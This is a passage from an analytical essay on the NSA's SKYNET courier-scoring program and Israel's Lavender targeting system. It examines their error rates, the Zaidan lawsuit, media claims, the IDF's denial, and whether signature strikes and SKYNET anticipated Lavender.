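Six of the top 100 were already under surveillance, 46 times the number expected by chance, so the scores were clearly related to whom the NSA was interested in. But being of interest to the NSA is a much looser standard than being a courier. The Intercept reported that the tasked selectors on the slide included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The other 94 were not under surveillance, and the slides do not show that anyone had yet checked who they were.

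The extra training examples may also have inflated the result. Before the team added them, only one of the top 100 was tasked. The new examples came from intelligence reports, so the NSA may well have been following many of those phones already. The slides do not make clear whether the team removed them from the 55 million it then ranked. If it did not, the result partly reflects phones the forest had been trained on.

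Another of the team's measures, the mean reciprocal rank, suggests that the top of the list may have held very few couriers. It averages one divided by each held-out courier's place in the ranking, so tenth place counts as 1/10. The team's best figure was 1/9.9. If any of the seven couriers had come first, the average would have been at least 1/7, so at least one random selector in a field of 100,000 outscored the best-placed courier. That scales up to very roughly 550 selectors in a field of 55 million, so the courier could have missed the top 500. The additional examples improved the false alarm rate but made this measure slightly worse, at 1/14.

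### Ahmad Zaidan

In their one named example, the slides identify the "highest scoring selector that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore" as probably belonging to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Beside his photograph, they give a terrorist watch list number and describe him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" belonged to neither group. He had interviewed bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, and his job required him to travel where militants lived and keep in touch with people who knew them. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called him first class and said that by the NSA's standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

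SKYNET was probably not the reason for the label. The Intercept pointed out that Zaidan already had a watch-list number, which suggests the government had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. The slides give no evidence for the label, and the NSA would not explain it.

The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) quotes one of its staff as saying that, with enough data, anyone can end up fitting a suspicious pattern. That is true, but Zaidan's high score was probably not due to chance. A reporter covering al-Qaeda and a courier working for it make similar journeys for different reasons, and metadata records only the journeys. The NSA team presented Zaidan as a demonstration that the method worked, but if he was telling the truth, the random forest measured his behaviour correctly and still identified the wrong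 man.

In March 2017 Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the US government. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Zaidan v. Trump*, Zaidan argued that because SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist, the government must also have put him on its "Kill List" of people whom American forces may kill. The government tried to stop him from relying on the leaked slides, but Judge Rosemary Collyer let him use them. In June 2018 she dismissed his claims because he was speculating that being on the SKYNET list meant he was also on the Kill List. She noted that he had not alleged that the United States had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list.

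Chesney (2018), in *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American Citizens Under the AUMF*, added that the terrorist watch list is far larger than the list of people to kill or capture, so most people on the watch list are not on the other. Collyer found that Zaidan had given no adequate reason to think he was on the Kill List, not that he was absent from it. Popular accounts still get this wrong. Spyscape's *SKYNET*, for instance, asserts that Zaidan's movements put him on a "so-called 'Kill List'".

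Zaidan did not appeal. Kareem's case lasted longer because he said that five air strikes had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016. Collyer dismissed the case in 2019 to protect state secrets. In January 2021 an appeals court set that ruling aside and held that Kareem had no standing to sue. Henderson (2021), in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, reasoned that many forces were fighting in Idlib and Aleppo at the time, and that nothing in the complaint plausibly showed that the strikes were American or aimed at him. No court has ruled on whether the government may use metadata to choose whom to kill.

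### "May be killing thousands"

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people", by Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup. Many readers took the article to mean that a faulty algorithm was choosing drone targets. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* described the system as "likely involved in identifying people to kill with flying robots".

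The article's main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* quotes his objection that the NSA had very few known terrorists to learn from. He added that if the agency had trained and tested the model on the same records, its assessment of the results was "completely bullshit".

The second objection, that the team tested the forest on its own training data, does not apply to the couriers, because the team held each one out of training before testing the forest on it. The objection may apply to the 100,000 random selectors, because the slides do not make clear whether the team used separate groups of them for training and testing. If the team used the same selectors for both, the forest had already been trained to classify them as non-couriers, and its false alarm rate on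 new selectors would be higher than 0.18%.

Ball gave SC Magazine a more careful version of the criticism. He called the random forest a good algorithm but said that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. He was right about the data, because seven selectors cannot represent all couriers, and the couriers the NSA had already found may have been unusually easy to find.

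Poor error rates do not show that anyone died unless the United States attacked people because of their scores. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the Ars Technica argument that drone strikes had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people since 2004 and that most of them, whom the US government had classified as extremists, may have been innocent. Some surely were, but that count begins eight years before the courier experiment. Also, 99,000 false alarms would be about 25 times the highest estimate of the dead, so the United States clearly did not attack everyone the forest flagged.

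The Guardian published a reply to the headline. *Bureaucratic Agency* (Gerwitz, 2016) reports that the reply described this as a normal way to sift a large body of data and argued that the slides presented an experiment, not a working system. The reply also argued that the people flagged were leads for tracking an organisation and unlikely to be targets themselves. The slides largely support this. The courier presentation labels its results "preliminary", and the second presentation describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates travel reports and decides which deserve attention. Analysts then looked for people who had travelled with a suspect or met him at his destination, and compared them with known suspects.

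Gerwitz also objected that blaming the algorithm, as the headline did, implies that a better one would solve the problem. He argued that it draws attention away from the officials who decide to kill people and from how they weigh the risk to others.

The rebuttals do not rule out that SKYNET contributed to a strike. Jim Treinen, a security executive, told SC Magazine that human analysts probably made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". An analyst could have put a high-scoring phone under surveillance and passed on what he learned to officials who later approved an attack. But no published document ties a SKYNET score to a strike, and the NSA refused to tell The Intercept how it used the results.

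Better evidence links a different kind of NSA phone tracking to strikes. In 2014 The Intercept reported, based partly on a former drone operator's account, that the United States often located targets through their phones. The blog Geographical Imaginations describes an NSA unit that gave phone locations to military and CIA officers and whose motto was "We Track 'Em, You Whack 'Em". The unit helped find people already chosen as targets, whereas SKYNET looked for new suspects.

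Writers on SKYNET often quote Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA until 2005 and then the CIA until 2009. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University in April 2014, he said, "We kill people based on metadata." Most retellings leave out his next sentence, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) explains that "this metadata" apparently meant the phone records that the NSA collected inside the United States. Hayden was therefore reassuring Americans, not withdrawing his statement about people abroad. His remark is good evidence that phone records helped the United States to kill people, but he had left the CIA three years before the courier experiment and did not mention SKYNET.

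## Whether these practices anticipated Lavender

No published document connects a SKYNET score to a drone strike. In April 2024, however, six Israeli intelligence officers said that scores from a system called Lavender had led to air strikes. All six had served in the Gaza war, which began after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. They spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call.

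### From score to air strike

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the Israeli army used to reserve the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. Officers had to cross-check the evidence against each one, which was manageable for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. A senior officer, B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

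The Israeli army used a machine-learning system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar characteristics and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone who scored above a chosen threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had 37,000 people.

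Intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, and judged that it was right in 90% of cases. About two weeks into the war, the army therefore let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each score. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He mainly checked from the voice that the target was a man, because Hamas's military wing had no women and a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

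Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home, and the air force then bombed the house. One officer said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said up to 15, though the limit changed over time. The American standard had, at least on paper, required near certainty that no civilians would be killed.

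### What the 10% measures

The officers' error rate is the share of marked people who were not militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000. SKYNET's false alarm rate was the share of all ordinary phone users who were wrongly flagged. Dividing Lavender's 3,700 mistakes by Gaza's population gives a comparable false alarm rate of about 0.16%, which is close to the 0.18% in SKYNET's first test and 20 times its best result.

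Yet nine in ten of the people on Lavender's list were reportedly militants, whereas nearly all the phones SKYNET flagged would have belonged to people who were not couriers. Lavender's task was easier because Gaza had tens of thousands of militants in a small population.

The main weakness of the 90% figure is that the staff counted an identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. An officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said they had trained it on data that included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted rescue workers as correct identifications. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since a random sample of 300 would usually be off by only three or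 four percentage points.

The error rate also depends on the score threshold. B. said that when officers ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower scores, and that Lavender then marked more police officers and civil defence workers as targets. The 90% accuracy figure from the original sample would not apply to those longer lists.

Even a correct score could lead the army to kill the wrong person. B. said most of the mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home with his family. Checking that the person was male would not catch these mistakes.

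One officer defended the short reviews by saying that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant. This is less convincing given that 100 analysts could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 people in about 46 eight-hour days. That would have slowed the bombing considerably, and the army may not have had 100 analysts to spare, but it was hardly impossible. B. argued instead that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The Uruzgan attack shows that human observers can make terrible mistakes, but nobody has published an error rate for the Israeli army's older method, so we can't tell whether Lavender was better or worse.

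### The Israeli denial

The Israel Defense Forces denied the central claim that it had an AI system that picks out militants or predicts who might be one. In its reply to The Guardian, which had seen the officers' accounts, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that the database was a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

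Parts of the two accounts are compatible, because the IDF described what its directives required and the officers described what they did. The IDF's wording would also fit a list of *unconfirmed* suspects, and the officers' complaint was that nobody confirmed them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

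The claim that the army does not try to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In 2023 "Col. Yoav", the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. Abraham obtained the footage and slides. Yoav described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that the army had used it in Gaza in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also stressed that people made the final decisions, so the lecture supports the officers' account of the technology but not their account of 20-second reviews.

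The claims about those reviews rest on the officers' testimony. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reporting unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. Still, six first-hand accounts are better evidence than there is for most of what has been written about SKYNET.

### Who claims a precedent

Blanchard and Bruun (2024), researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* that bias in the military domain "is not unique to AI". A footnote gives the example of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets, and cites Shoker's book and Heller's article on signature strikes.

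In August 2025, SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* called the use of proxies in targeting "a practice (and a related debate) that predates AI". It warned that AI could make the problem worse, because software may find patterns in the proxies that its designers did not intend. For example, a system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of militancy in a community where many civilians use them. The paper cites Heller and Shoker here too. Other notes cite Abraham's report on Lavender when discussing AI-assisted targeting and human approval as a rubber stamp. The paper does not argue that signature strikes led to Lavender.

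Blanchard and Bruun's footnote also cites *International Humanitarian Law and a Gender Perspective in the Planning and Conduct* (Murphy, Iwanowska and Lindvall, 2024), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and two Nordic partners. In the foreword, the ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, and the heads of the partner organisations warn that gender bias "might skew what civilian harm 'counts'" when armed forces plan operations. Their warning is relevant to a rule that counts dead men as combatants, but none of the report's three chapters is about AI.

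The ICRC's blog has published more on algorithms, including posts by the researcher Ingvild Bode, but outside authors wrote these posts, not the ICRC. In one, Bruun and Bo of SIPRI call bias "not a new problem in military settings", but they do not name signature strikes or Lavender.

Campaigners and commentators have made the comparison much more directly. Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, gave a talk at the United Nations in October 2025 titled *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*. Acheson (2025) proposed treating "existing targeting practices for armed drones as a warning about AI", argued that programmers could write the "signatures" of human beings into a weapon's code, and then gave Lavender as a case study of bias. Acheson claimed that drone targeting and Lavender carry similar risks, but did not suggest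 that Israel copied the United States.

Acheson also said that Lavender's male-only check categorised all men as terrorists, but Abraham's account does not support this. Gaza has more than a million males, and Lavender marked at most 37,000 people, about 3% of that number. Officers used the check to remove women from a list that Lavender had already made.

*Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in the newsletter Forever Wars, went further. It called Lavender "an AI for Signature Strikes" and presented it as the result of mass surveillance that people working on the Snowden documents had warned about. It compared Lavender with the CIA's strikes partly because the attackers might not know who a target was. But the officers described lists of people whom the army could link to a home and a family, and some errors arose because civilians shared a name and nickname with a militant.

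### How similar they were

"Anticipated" can mean that the earlier practices resembled Lavender or that Lavender developed from them. The resemblance is easier to test.

| | Signature strikes | SKYNET | Lavender, as the officers described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was judged | Behaviour and location, mostly seen from the air | Travel and phone use | Similarity to known militants across many kinds of data |
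| Was the person named? | No | Not at first; the score belonged to a phone or SIM card | Yes |
| Role of sex and age | Observers treated "military-age males" with more suspicion | Neither appears among the known features | Officers checked sex after scoring; age was not a condition |
| How errors were measured | No published measure | Tests on seven known courier selectors and 100,000 random ones | Hand check of several hundred marked people |
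| Scale | Probably most of several hundred strikes | 55 million selectors scored | Most of 2.3 million people scored; up to 37,000 marked |
| Human review | Hours or days of surveillance, then approval | Analysts assessed leads; no known link to a strike | About 20 seconds per person, plus a check on expected civilian deaths |

Lavender's method was most like SKYNET's. Both were trained on known members of a group and scored a large population by similarity to them, and people chose the threshold. They may also have used some of the same clues. SKYNET looked for frequent changes of handset or SIM card. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a machine much like Lavender and suggests looking for people who change phones every few months or often change address.

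Such clues become less useful once a war begins. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime, and bombing also forces families to move. SIPRI calls this "data drift", meaning that conditions no longer match the data used to train a system. A civilian who has fled his home and borrowed a phone may look more like a militant than he did before the war.

In its consequences, Lavender was more like signature strikes, because people were killed based on inferences from their behaviour. But drone crews in signature strikes had watched what people did without knowing their names, while the Israeli officers had a man's name and address but, by their own account, had often not looked at what he had done. In that respect, Lavender was closer to personality strikes, with a kill list produced on a large scale.

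Identifying someone by name does not establish that he is a lawful target. Heller's two questions also apply here, namely whether the trait makes someone targetable and whether the evidence for it is good enough. Checking a sample by hand addressed only the second question. If "Hamas operative" included police officers and rescue workers, even a perfectly accurate system would have marked civilians.

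Both American practices also kept people more involved than Lavender reportedly did. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines a decision-support system as a tool that informs a human decision, so that a mistake causes harm only if someone acts on it. Lavender nominally fits this definition. But the paper warns that users can start to approve outputs passively, and an officer who checks only a target's sex has little chance of noticing any other mistake.

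### Whether Israel borrowed from the United States

The evidence that Lavender was derived from the US practices is much weaker. Acheson, Forever Wars and the SIPRI papers offer no evidence that Lavender's designers studied signature strikes or SKYNET. Journalists published the SKYNET slides in 2015, so Israeli engineers could have read them, but methods that learn from labelled examples were already standard in civilian computing. Two intelligence agencies with phone records and a list of known suspects could easily have arrived at the same idea independently.

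Abraham's sources describe an Israeli origin for Lavender. The Israeli army already had a procedure for killing named commanders in their homes, and after 7 October it wanted to apply it to tens of thousands of junior members. The commander of Unit 8200 had argued in his book that people were a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and the army had used a similar system in 2021. This evidence doesn't rule out American influence, but Lavender can be explained without it.

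The old practices could also influence new systems through data. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) point out that if an army has watched and attacked some places more than others, its records will reflect that history even when they are accurate. If an army also recorded unidentified dead men as militants and trained software on those records, its old presumption would become part of the new system. No one has reported that the United States or Israel did this.

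### Counting the dead in Gaza

The American counting rule, which reportedly presumed that military-age males killed in a strike zone were combatants, resembles how Israeli units reported deaths more than it resembles Lavender. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so the named fighters made up about 17%. Israeli officials had publicly claimed as many as 20,000 dead militants, which would be 38%. The army said the reported figures were wrong.

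An intelligence source who had accompanied troops told the reporters that soldiers relabeled people as terrorists in their tallies after those people had died. This resembles what officials told The New York Times in 2012 about the CIA, but the source was describing what units did in the field, and the reporters did not produce a written rule. The standard for the database was stricter, because intelligence officers had to match a death to a particular fighter.

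Many readers concluded from the database that 83% of the dead were civilians. That calculation assumes that everyone not named in the database was a civilian, which is the opposite of the American rule's assumption. Some of them were probably fighters whom Israeli intelligence had failed to identify, so the true share of civilians could be lower. But the gap between the 8,900 fighters named in the database and the 20,000 claimed publicly suggests that the public claims included many people whom the army's intelligence could not name as fighters.
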